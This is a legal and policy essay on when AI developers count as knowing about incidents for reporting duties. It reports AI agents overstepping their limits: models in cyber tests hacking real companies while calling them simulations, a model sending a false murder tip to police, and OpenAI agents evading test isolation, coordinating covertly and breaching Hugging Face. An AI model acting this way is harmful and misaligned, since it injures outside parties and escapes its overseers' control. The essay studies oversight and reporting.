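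Would a competent developer have read the transcripts within a week? Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 5% sample would have had only a 26% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have had to sample about 39% for a 95% chance. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

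Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how often a model does something. It is hard to defend as a safeguard against a single serious break-in, because an automated search, though incomplete, found three incidents within about a day. To its credit, Anthropic followed up the first clear warning within two days, but it can be criticised for not searching for incidents before it had that warning.

### Events, behaviour and ability

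In Anthropic's case, the company was running these tests to measure how well its models could hack, and the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Its staff would not have been surprised to learn that Claude could do this. But nobody had recognised that Claude had done it to real companies, or that it was inclined to continue despite signs that the targets were real. One transcript can be evidence of what a model did, what it tends to do and what it can do, and a developer may understand one of these long before the others.

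In July, Anthropic first judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended. It based this partly on the models' written reasoning, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had therefore misunderstood the evidence about the models' behaviour when it first read it on 24 July, and it took more than a month to correct the mistake.

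A sensible reader would arguably have reached the right interpretation sooner, since Anthropic had already reported in July that one model recognised a target as real and continued anyway. But Anthropic published that account six days after finding the incidents, and said its analysis was limited because it had moved quickly. A law that penalised the mistaken interpretation would encourage developers to publish later. It is better to let them amend an early report, as the three states do.

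People also misread evidence when they are not in a hurry. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some of the environments (sets of tasks) that it used for training, because models could cheat in them. Anthropic reported that the people who checked the flags sometimes dismissed correct ones as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Whether these reviewers had reasonable grounds to believe the accurate information they received depends on the monitors' record. A sensible person would have believed a new flag if nine in ten earlier ones had been right. If only one in ten had been right, it would have been careless to dismiss a new flag without a further check, but the flag alone would hardly have supported a belief.

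### The case for counting them as known

Some people would say that a developer should count as knowing whatever its model can do. The argument goes like this:

1. The developer made the model and decided how to use it.
2. The developer holds the model and the records, and before release nobody else can look.
3. Someone who alone can discover a fact should not benefit from failing to discover it.
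4. So the law should treat the developer as knowing everything its model can do.

Making a model gives a developer a responsibility to find out what it can do, but doesn't mean the developer already knows. Developers train a model on a huge amount of material and then test it to see what it has learned, rather than adding abilities one by one as a baker adds nuts to a cake.

The second premise is strong for unreleased models. In Anthropic's case, even the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. There are exceptions, because developers give some outsiders access. On 4 August, the UK's AISI reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic later gave METR access to transcripts and staff. After release, anyone with an account can examine the model.

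The third premise is the persuasive one, and developers' incentives not to test are a good reason to accept it. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise supports penalising only developers that failed to look, and the conclusion would also penalise a developer that looked as hard as anyone could and found nothing.

A duty to report capabilities would also be impractical if a developer "knew" of every capability from the moment training produced it. The reporting period would start for all of them at once, including those that no one could describe or report.

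### The case against

The opposing argument starts from the meaning of the word:

1. Someone knows a fact only if they are aware of it.
2. Nobody at the developer was aware of the capability.
3. So the developer did not know of it.
4. Nobody can report what they are unaware of.
5. So a duty to report should not begin until someone becomes aware.

The first premise matches the Supreme Court's holding on actual knowledge in *Sulyma*, but it needs some care, because people know many things they aren't thinking about, such as their own address while they're asleep. Perhaps a company's files are its memory, in which case the company knows what is in them even when nobody has them open.

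*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, makes the best-known case for treating records as memory. Its argument would apply much better to a test result that staff read, filed and forgot than to one that no one ever opened. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. Otto trusts his notebook, consults it all the time and accepted each entry when he wrote it, whereas no one has ever accepted what an unread transcript contains.

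The fourth premise is true only of the day the report is due. A driver asleep at the wheel can't brake, but we still blame them for setting out exhausted. Similarly, a developer that can't report a break-in today because nobody has read the transcript could have arranged for someone to read it last month. So the argument establishes that the developer did not break the reporting duty by staying silent, but leaves open whether it had already done something wrong.

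In *Should Have Known* (2017), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg explains what that earlier wrong might be. He argues that a person should have known a fact when other people are entitled to expect something of the person's knowledge, meeting that expectation would require knowing the fact, and the person doesn't know it. A doctor who has stopped reading medical journals may have no evidence that a treatment is dangerous, but patients are still entitled to expect the doctor to know, because keeping up with research is part of the job.

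On this account, a developer can fail to meet an expectation even if nothing its staff had read pointed to the capability. The expectation comes from the developer's role. When a company publishes a safety framework or assures people that its tests are contained, others are entitled to rely on it to check for such capabilities.

Goldberg's third condition also matters for the law. Someone who should have known something did not know it, so "constructive knowledge" is a misleading name for a kind of ignorance for which the law holds people responsible. Legislators can still attach the same penalties to it as to actual knowledge, but they need a reason other than the name.

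It is harder to say what people are entitled to expect from an industry with few settled practices. In April 2026, many competent engineers might have thought it was enough to review a sample of transcripts. After July, few would. But if expectations came only from common practice, a careless industry could set its own standard. The court refused to allow that in the 1932 tugboat case. A better basis is what the developer could have done with reasonable effort and expense, given the harm at stake. On either basis, nobody is entitled to expect a developer to know what no available method could reveal.

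### When nobody could have known

At least one court has held companies responsible for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have discovered it. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos workers and their families sued manufacturers and distributors for not warning them of the danger. The companies answered that nobody could have discovered it when they sold the products, but the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this defence. ELR's digest of the case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982), explains that the case concerned strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Since fault was irrelevant, the court imputed knowledge of the danger to the companies regardless of the state of science at the time.

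The court had practical reasons, including that the companies could spread the cost of injuries through their prices. It also expected liability to encourage safety research, and it feared that juries would be confused by expert argument about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

It was doubtful that the danger had been undiscoverable. In its opinion, in a passage on vLex, the court noted a substantial dispute about what the companies knew and when. It also mentioned a Texas judge who thought the industry could be taken to have known by the mid-1930s. The court ruled on what would follow if the companies were right about the science.

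In 1984 the New Jersey Supreme Court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. The case, *Feldman v Lederle* (reproduced by LSU), concerned an antibiotic that had discoloured a patient's teeth. The manufacturer said that the side effect had been unknown when it issued its warnings, and a jury found in its favour. The supreme court told the appeal court to reconsider the case in light of *Beshada*, but the appeal court sided with the company again. The supreme court then held that a drug company is liable only for dangers it knew of or could have known of, and that the company must prove it could not have known. *Beshada* was never overruled, and a 2020 opinion from the New Jersey Courts restated its rule on dangers that were "undiscoverable at the time".

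California's Supreme Court rejected the *Beshada* approach in another asbestos case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific and medical knowledge available when it made and distributed the product. As in *Borel*, a company can't defend itself by saying it didn't know what experts knew, but it isn't liable for failing to warn of dangers that nobody could have found.

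*Feldman*'s rule on proof may be the most useful part of this history for AI. A developer that claims a capability was undetectable should have to prove it, because the developer has the old model, the test records and the staff who know which methods were available. An injured person without access to these would find it almost impossible to prove that the capability could have been detected.

European law also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The EU's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because the test is objective, the manufacturer's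 own ignorance doesn't count. In a 1997 case on the same defence in the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this knowledge as including the most advanced, provided that it was accessible at the time. A testing method published in an open paper would presumably qualify, while a rival laboratory's secret method would not.

The directive also accounts for improvements in elicitation methods. The defence depends on what was discoverable when the product reached the market or entered service, or while it was still within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and can update it at any time probably keeps that control. If so, it could no longer rely on what was discoverable at release once a better test appeared.

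The 1985 directive let member states remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, and Spain did so for food and medicines. The new directive lets states keep such rules if they notify the Commission. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if these serve the public interest and are proportionate. People injured by the same undetectable defect could therefore win compensation in one member state and lose in another. A claimant would also have to persuade the court that a dangerous ability made the model defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect.

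### Paying for harm and reporting late

In *Beshada*, the court imputed knowledge to the companies in order to decide who should pay for injuries, so the case is weak support for treating unrecognised capabilities as known. Suppose a criminal disables a hospital's systems using a capability that nobody could have detected, and a patient is hurt. There is a respectable argument that the developer should bear the cost instead of the patient, because the developer profits from the model and can buy insurance. That argument doesn't depend on what the developer knew.

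A penalty for late reporting is meant instead to get information to the government quickly. Fining a developer for failing to report an undetectable capability wouldn't make any report arrive sooner. It might encourage some research into better tests, as the New Jersey court hoped liability would in the asbestos case, but a law could do that more directly by requiring the research.

This suggests that a developer does not know about a capability that nobody has recognised, but that failing to recognise it may still breach a duty to look, and that the developer must report it once somebody recognises it.

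The middle view requires all five developers in the opening histories to report soon after 1 September, when they first recognised what their model could do. Four of them may also have broken a duty to look, depending on what tests and reviews were reasonable. The fifth, whose model had an undetectable ability, did nothing wrong, though it might still have to compensate anyone who was hurt. If the legal test is reasonable belief, however, the developer whose engineer misread the transcript may have been late since February, because someone there had already learned the facts.

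Someone who favours the stricter view could object that none of this helps the victims, since an organisation that a model broke into in January was exposed until August whether the developer had misread the model's transcripts or never opened them. That is true, and it is a good reason to make the duty to look demanding and to require compensation for the harm. Treating the developer as having known since January would increase what it has to pay, but would not have warned the organisation any earlier.

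The more serious weakness is that the middle view needs both a real duty to look for capabilities and a duty to report them. The American state laws are weak on the first and lack the second, so a developer in any of the five histories might have nothing to report on 1 September and have broken no duty. Adopting the middle view would mean adding both duties.

When something goes wrong, people find it difficult to keep a delay in detecting the problem separate from a delay in reporting it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up witness tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, and no detective saw it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic told them that it had discovered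 the tip on 28 September. In a statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

For the first 72 days of that delay, nobody at Anthropic had noticed the tip. Anthropic then knew about it for nine days before notifying the police. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notice a day later and reports that it followed technical checks. Nine days would meet a 15-day deadline that started on discovery but miss a 72-hour one by six days, although a single false tip is nowhere near a critical safety incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and the company notified each government agency involved.

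A stricter deadline could have cut the nine days to three, but it would not have shortened the 72 days. According to ITmedia, Anthropic's July review at first concentrated on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later included tests that used real websites. The tip was five days old when that review began, so a wider search in July might well have found it two months earlier.

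## Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Anthropic dated its discovery of the false tip to 28 September, presumably because someone who worked there noticed it that day. A company has no mind of its own, so a law that depends on what a company knows needs an attribution rule to determine whose knowledge counts as the company's. The American AI statutes refer to what a "frontier developer" discovers or learns but don't specify which of its people must discover or learn it, so courts would have to decide.

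The choice matters because information can take time to spread within a company. Suppose the colleague who reread the log on 9 June understood enough for a report to be due, but the head of safety didn't hear about it until 30 June. New York's 72-hour reporting period would end on 12 June if the colleague's knowledge counts, and on 3 July if only the head of safety's does.

### Four attribution rules

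Under American medical-device law, a manufacturer counts as knowing what any of its employees knows. It generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it has "become aware" of such an event when an employee acquires information that reasonably suggests one. *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, confirms that this can be any employee. If a hospital calls to say that a pump has injured a patient, the 30 days start when the receptionist takes the call. The trade publication MD+DI therefore stresses that manufacturers should train all their staff to pass such news on quickly.

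Under this rule, a company gains nothing by leaving bad news with junior staff. The weakness is that the receptionist may not realize the call matters. Thirty days is usually enough time to catch that mistake, but 72 hours could pass before the receptionist returns from a long weekend.

The FDA counts the knowledge of a narrower group for its most urgent reports, which are due within five working days when the public needs protection from an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The five days start when that need becomes clear to someone who manages scientific, technical or regulatory staff, or whose job includes collecting and reporting adverse events. Hospitals have ten days from when medical personnel learn of an event. But ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care* lists the moment the reporting manager hears of the event as one possible starting point, so in practice a hospital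 may start counting later than the rule requires.

Under consumer-product law, the regulator attributes safety information to a company only when it reaches an employee "capable of appreciating the significance of the information" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Time computations*, 2005). The regulator ordinarily allows up to five days for it to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting, whose own knowledge counts immediately. If the information isn't clearly reportable, the company can normally take up to ten days to investigate, and then has 24 hours to report. Weekends and holidays don't count, so the process can take 16 working days, or more than three weeks.

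This is fairer to companies than the any-employee rule, but it invites arguments about who was capable. The Consumer Product Safety Commission limits these arguments by asking what can reasonably be expected of the employee, so a security engineer who was distracted that day still counts. The five days are too long for AI incidents, since New York's entire reporting period is shorter. One day would be more suitable.

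A leaders-only rule counts only the knowledge of the people who run the company or are in charge of the matter. English criminal law traditionally used a version of this rule. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco manager had failed to notice that his shop had run out of the cut-price washing powder it was still advertising. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the manager's fault was not Tesco's, because he was not part of the company's directing mind.

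The rule makes some sense for duties that only leaders can carry out, such as stopping a major test. But it rewards leaders who arrange not to be told things. When the US Congress widened the meaning of "knowingly" in the False Claims Act in 1986, a Senate committee wanted to catch the "ostrich-like" conduct of officers who shield themselves from what their subordinates know.

Under the sum rule, a company counts as knowing everything its employees know between them, even if no one employee knows all of it. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the rule in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had 15 days to report cash transactions above $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch 31 times, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank reported none of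 these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this could allow the jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeal judges replied that large companies divide knowledge among departments, and that a company can't claim innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

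The decision let the jury add up only the employees' knowledge, not their intentions. To convict the bank, the jury also had to find that an employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. There was also good evidence that some employees individually knew the whole requirement. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Yet the jury acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank to break the law, so adding up the employees' knowledge may still have influenced the verdict against the bank.

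In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected the sum rule under the False Claims Act. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material while working for businesses with an interest in the subject. The trial judge had told the jury to pool all the employees' knowledge. The appeal judges set aside the fraud verdict because the jury could have based it on "scraps of innocent knowledge" even if nobody knew about both the contract and the conflicting work. They called this "loose constructive knowledge" and said Congress's penalties for deliberate ignorance and recklessness already dealt with companies that divide up knowledge.

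The sum rule has survived elsewhere. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) describes the conviction of the Californian utility PG&E, after a pipe explosion near San Francisco, as based on collective corporate knowledge.

Combining clues from several employees can produce a strong belief even when no single employee has one. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous starts at 2%, and three employees each see a different, independent clue that multiplies the odds by four. Each of them should put the chance at about 8%. Anyone who saw all three clues would put it at 57%, which is probably enough for a reasonable belief. But somebody has to notice that the clues belong together, and among 1,000 staff reports there are more than 166 million possible groups of three.

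### What OpenAI knew about its agents

The Hugging Face incident shows how much these rules can differ. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working separately exchanged information. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

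On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. In its technical report, OpenAI says responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders opened a security incident and found that an internal software service was compromised. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

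In the timeline that CSIS cited, OpenAI discovered the coordination through the outage, but this later account suggests that some staff already knew.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this exchange was when OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

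The table shows when OpenAI would probably have known four things under each rule. It assumes that the team made its observation on 26 May, and that under the capable-employee rule the news took the full five working days to reach the responsible official.

| Whose knowledge counts | Event: agents were getting round the limits on their tests | Capability: agents could work together to move through OpenAI's network | Risk: agents might attack outsiders | Event: agents had broken into Hugging Face |
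| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any employee | 26 May | 27 June | No clear date before 20 July | 20 July |
| Capable employee, plus five working days | 2 June | 6 July | No clear date before 20 July | 20 July |
| Responsible leaders only | 5 July, in part | 19 or 20 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Sum of all employees | 26 May | 27 June | 5 July | 20 July |

All four rules give the same date for the break-in itself, because no human at OpenAI had connected the company's agents to it before 20 July. That was about a week after the break-in happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The choice of attribution rule would therefore not have changed the deadline for reporting the break-in, if it was reportable at all.

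The rules differ on the earlier warnings, which came when OpenAI could still have prevented the attack. Late May was more than six weeks before the break-in, and 27 June was two weeks before it. Under the capable-employee rule, OpenAI would have known by 6 July that its agents could work together in this way. It would therefore have restarted the tests on 7 July with that knowledge, even though the leaders handling the incident didn't have it. (Friday 3 July was a public holiday, which gave the news an extra day to travel.)

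The sum rule is the only one under which OpenAI clearly knew of the risk before the attack. By 5 July, different people at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet, that they were working together, and that an internal service was compromised. Nobody is known to have had all three facts, but someone who did might reasonably have feared that outsiders were at risk.

Some of these dates are open to dispute. OpenAI describes the observers in May only as "an internal team". If they specialised in how agents behave, they could surely understand what they saw, but that is less certain if they worked on something else and happened to notice it. The responders of 27 June are an easier case because their job was to assess alerts, so they count as capable even though they misjudged this one. More evidence may emerge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports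 that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

### The warnings to executives

The leaders-only row may understate what OpenAI's executives knew. In September, The New York Times reported, in an article republished by DT Next, that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

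OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting safety issues, and recognised a need to improve its security faster. The newspaper had seen the messages but did not publish them in full, and its sources were anonymous. It also acknowledged that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. So there may be context that would make the executives' answer look better, although Pusateri's quoted remarks don't dispute the exchange.

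If the report is accurate, the executives knew about a gap in monitoring. That isn't knowledge of an event or of a capability, because the emails, as described, contained no report of an agent misbehaving. It also falls short of wilful blindness unless the executives thought it highly probable that the tests were missing something. But leaders who have heard that the company may be missing incidents can't very well defend themselves by saying that the absence of bad news reassured them.

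### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) had a similar problem with scattered knowledge, over a much longer period. The ignition switch in several of its small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. By 2005, engineers knew that cars were stalling but treated this as an inconvenience for customers. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in June 2014 that the engineers hadn't realised the airbags would fail too, though other people at GM knew how the airbags worked.

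In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash linked the ignition switch to the airbags' failure to deploy. GM had his report in its files for years but did not act on it. According to Valukas, the company's most senior executives learned of the defect only in the winter of 2013–14. GM began recalling cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

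American carmakers must notify their regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. GM knew of its defect only in that last winter under a leaders-only rule, but perhaps in 2005, and by 2007 at the latest, under the sum rule. In a settlement with federal prosecutors in September 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million and accepted that some of its staff had known since about spring 2012 that the switch could stop the airbags from deploying.

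The prosecutors dated GM's knowledge from when particular people had put the facts together, so their approach is closest to the capable-employee rule. That date was enough to show that GM had kept silent for nearly two years. It doesn't cover the years before 2012, when the company had most of the facts but nobody had combined them. Those years look more like a failure to investigate than a failure to report.

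### Can a group know what none of its members knows?

Under the sum rule, facts held by different people add up to knowledge, even if nobody ever puts them together. Logicians have an exact version of this idea, called distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of something if it follows from what its members know between them. Suppose one engineer knows that either model A or model B broke into a server, and another knows that it was either B or C. They have distributed knowledge that it was B, even if they never speak to each other.

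The definition of distributed knowledge is useful in logic but too broad for law, because it includes everything that follows from what a group's members know, however hard it is to work out. Mathematicians who know the axioms of arithmetic would have distributed knowledge of every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

Some philosophers nevertheless think that groups can know more than their members do. In *Social Knowing* (2010), Alexander Bird argues that the scientific community can know a published result that everyone has forgotten, because scientists can still look it up and use it. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how a navy crew finds its ship's position. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks, and another plots them on a chart. No sailor does the whole job, but the crew's routine reliably combines their information.

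OpenAI seems to have had no such routine before the attack. The team that saw the message board in May and the responders who found it in June each had part of the evidence, but nothing ensured that their findings reached the leaders who restarted the tests. Even on Bird's and Hutchins's accounts, it is doubtful that OpenAI knew what those findings showed when taken together.

Margaret Gilbert developed another view, on which a group believes what its members have jointly committed to accept. Jennifer Lackey objects in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that this view can't distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies. The directors of a tobacco company might agree, for the sake of profits, to maintain that smoking is safe, although each knows it is not. Gilbert's view would make a very bad legal rule, because a company could avoid knowing something by agreeing not to accept it.

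Lackey ties a group's beliefs more closely to those of its members. On her account, roughly, a group believes something when a significant share of its operative members believe it and their reasons fit together. Operative members are those with authority over the matter. She also denies that a group can know something that none of its members is aware of. Knowledge is supposed to guide action, and a group can hardly act on a fact that nobody in it has noticed.

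This seems right about scattered facts, but it doesn't settle who the operative members are. If they were the leaders who handled the July outage, OpenAI did not know about the message board when it restarted the tests, but if they were the responders with authority over the 27 June alert, it did. Requiring a significant share of the operative members is also too strict for a reporting duty. One security engineer who understands that a model has attacked a real company should be enough to start the reporting period.

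The D.C. Circuit's description of the sum rule as loose constructive knowledge therefore seems accurate. If reasonable internal communication would have connected facts that nobody put together, the company should have known what they showed. The sum rule does put more pressure on companies to communicate, as a defender of the First Circuit could reply, but it also applies to a company that communicated well and still missed a connection. Legislators can avoid that by requiring reasonable routines for passing on safety information and penalising companies that lack them.

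### Outside testers, monitors and AI agents

All four rules were designed for human employees. Frontier developers also rely on outside testers, automated monitors and AI agents, any of which may detect an incident before an employee does.

Suppose an engineer at an outside security firm notices on 15 April that a developer's model has attacked a real company, and tells the developer on 24 April. Under a rule that counts only what employees know, the developer knew on 24 April. The date would often be earlier under American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. That law generally treats a company as knowing what its representatives learn if the information matters to the work they are doing for it. So if the developer had hired the firm to test the model, the developer could count as knowing from 15 April.

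A government institute or an independent evaluator doesn't act on the developer's behalf, so its knowledge should count only once it tells the developer. Similarly, under medical-device law, a manufacturer's 30 days to report can start with information "from any source", but only after the information reaches the manufacturer. If an independent evaluator's findings counted as the developer's knowledge immediately, developers would be more reluctant to let evaluators in. That argument is weaker for hired testers, whose contracts can require them to pass on serious findings within a day. Without a rule for hired testers, a developer could delay knowing about its models by outsourcing the tests.

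If an automated monitor sends an alert that nobody reads, none of the four rules attributes knowledge to the company. But American commercial law has long had a rule for messages that reach an organisation without reaching the right person. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, such a notice takes effect at the latest when it would have reached the person handling the transaction if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Due diligence includes maintaining reasonable routines for passing on important information.

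This would work well for serious alerts. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and it expects responders to pause that activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a severe alert sat unread for a week, a court could reasonably count the company as knowing of it from about half an hour after detection. The approach would work less well for minor alerts, because a monitor may raise thousands of them and no sensible routine would send every one to a person.

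This could penalise companies that monitor a lot, since a developer with no monitors receives no alerts. For example, the monitors that read the reasoning of OpenAI's models were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The answer is to require monitoring as well as testing.

A stranger question is whether a company counts as knowing what its AI agents write about their actions while they carry them out. According to OpenAI, one agent wrote during the attack on Hugging Face that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", and others wrote that they would not take part. If human employees had written this on 11 July, OpenAI would have known about the attack nine days before it did.

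It is better to treat an agent's written reasoning as a record that the developer should have known about from the time a competent team would have read it. There is a case for treating agents like employees instead, since developers now give them work that employees used to do. But courts generally don't attribute an employee's knowledge to a company when the employee is acting against it, as when an accountant steals money and hides the theft. Nobody expects the accountant to report the theft, and an agent that is cheating on a test is in much the same position. Treating agents like employees would also make reporting deadlines hard to meet. Forlini reported that METR and Redwood Research had found 70,000 messages on the board from about 1,200 agents, and a deadline that started with the first incriminating message would often expire before any human saw it.

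That approach doesn't suit an agent whose job is to look for incidents. Suppose AI agents instead of people had been on call at OpenAI on 27 June, had traced the alert to the message board, and had decided the test could continue. Under the any-employee rule, OpenAI would have learned nothing that day, because no employee was involved. A developer could then reduce what it legally knows by replacing its responders with software. The law should therefore attribute to the company whatever its monitoring and response agents find, from the time a reasonable routine would have brought it to a person's attention.

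## Duties that apply before anyone is sure

Attributing an AI agent's findings to the developer helps only if the agent has found something. A duty to report an incident can't start until someone or something has noticed a sign of one, but a pre-deployment duty can start earlier because the developer chooses when to release its model. A law or safety policy can therefore require the developer to add safeguards while it is still unsure what the model can do.

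Company policies are more likely than statutes to impose duties before anyone is sure what a model can do. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a commitment that a company wrote for itself can become a legal duty.

### Who has to prove what

Most safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. If a policy requires these safeguards only once tests show that a model has reached the threshold, a developer with poor or inconclusive tests could release the model without the safeguards.

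A cannot-rule-out standard shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must apply the safeguards unless it can show that the model has not reached the threshold. Doubt is no longer a reason to omit them. Medicines regulators work in much the same way, since a company can't sell a new drug merely because nobody has shown that it is harmful.

In practice, ruling out a capability has to mean reducing the probability that the model has it below some low threshold, because a test score shows only the least a model can do and can't prove that a capability is absent. In the earlier example, one negative test lowered the probability from 20% to 7%. If the threshold is 1%, that model would need safeguards both before and after the test.

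The standard also changes the developer's incentive to avoid testing. In the earlier biological-weapons example, a developer under an actual-knowledge rule saved an average of $6 million by skipping the full test. Under a cannot-rule-out rule, skipping it leaves a 10% chance that the model has the ability, so the developer must spend $50 million on safeguards. The weak test doesn't help, because a negative result would still leave a chance of about 8%, and the developer would have to pay for both the test and the safeguards. The full test becomes by far the cheapest choice, without a regulator having to work out the right penalty.

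That result assumes that somebody checks what the developer counts as ruled out. If the developer could declare 8% low enough, it would go back to running the weak test.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. These protections make it harder to misuse a model to develop weapons, such as biological ones, and harder to steal its weights. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could stay on the lower standard only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". A model that might be close to a threshold therefore didn't qualify, even if nobody had shown that it had crossed one.

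In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the ASL-3 Standard. But the model had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the key tests, so the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic gave slightly different reasons in its public announcement, saying that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution and that acting early let it refine the protections before it needed them.

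Anthropic had to apply the stricter protections if the policy put the burden of proof on the company, but could have declined them if the policy only allowed caution. The difference had little practical effect in 2025 because Anthropic chose to apply them. It would matter in a later case under SB 53, where a court would have to decide whether a developer had broken its framework or merely declined an optional precaution.

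OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks using a browser and other tools. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

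OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in its system card, the document on tests and safeguards published with the model. The company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" of the capability but had chosen a "precautionary approach". Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, even though the company couldn't be sure they were necessary. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended that other developers follow OpenAI's example.

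OpenAI's wording is vaguer than Anthropic's, because a company can lack definitive evidence whether it thinks the chance of a capability is 5% or 90%. Outsiders therefore can't tell how likely a capability must be before OpenAI acts. OpenAI used almost the same sentence for GPT-5, and by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was treating the new model as High in biology "like other recent models".

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

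In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. A chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's under every attribution rule, so a regulator could use the post as evidence that OpenAI believed the model was over the threshold. Altman may only have been using shorthand for the decision to treat the model as High.

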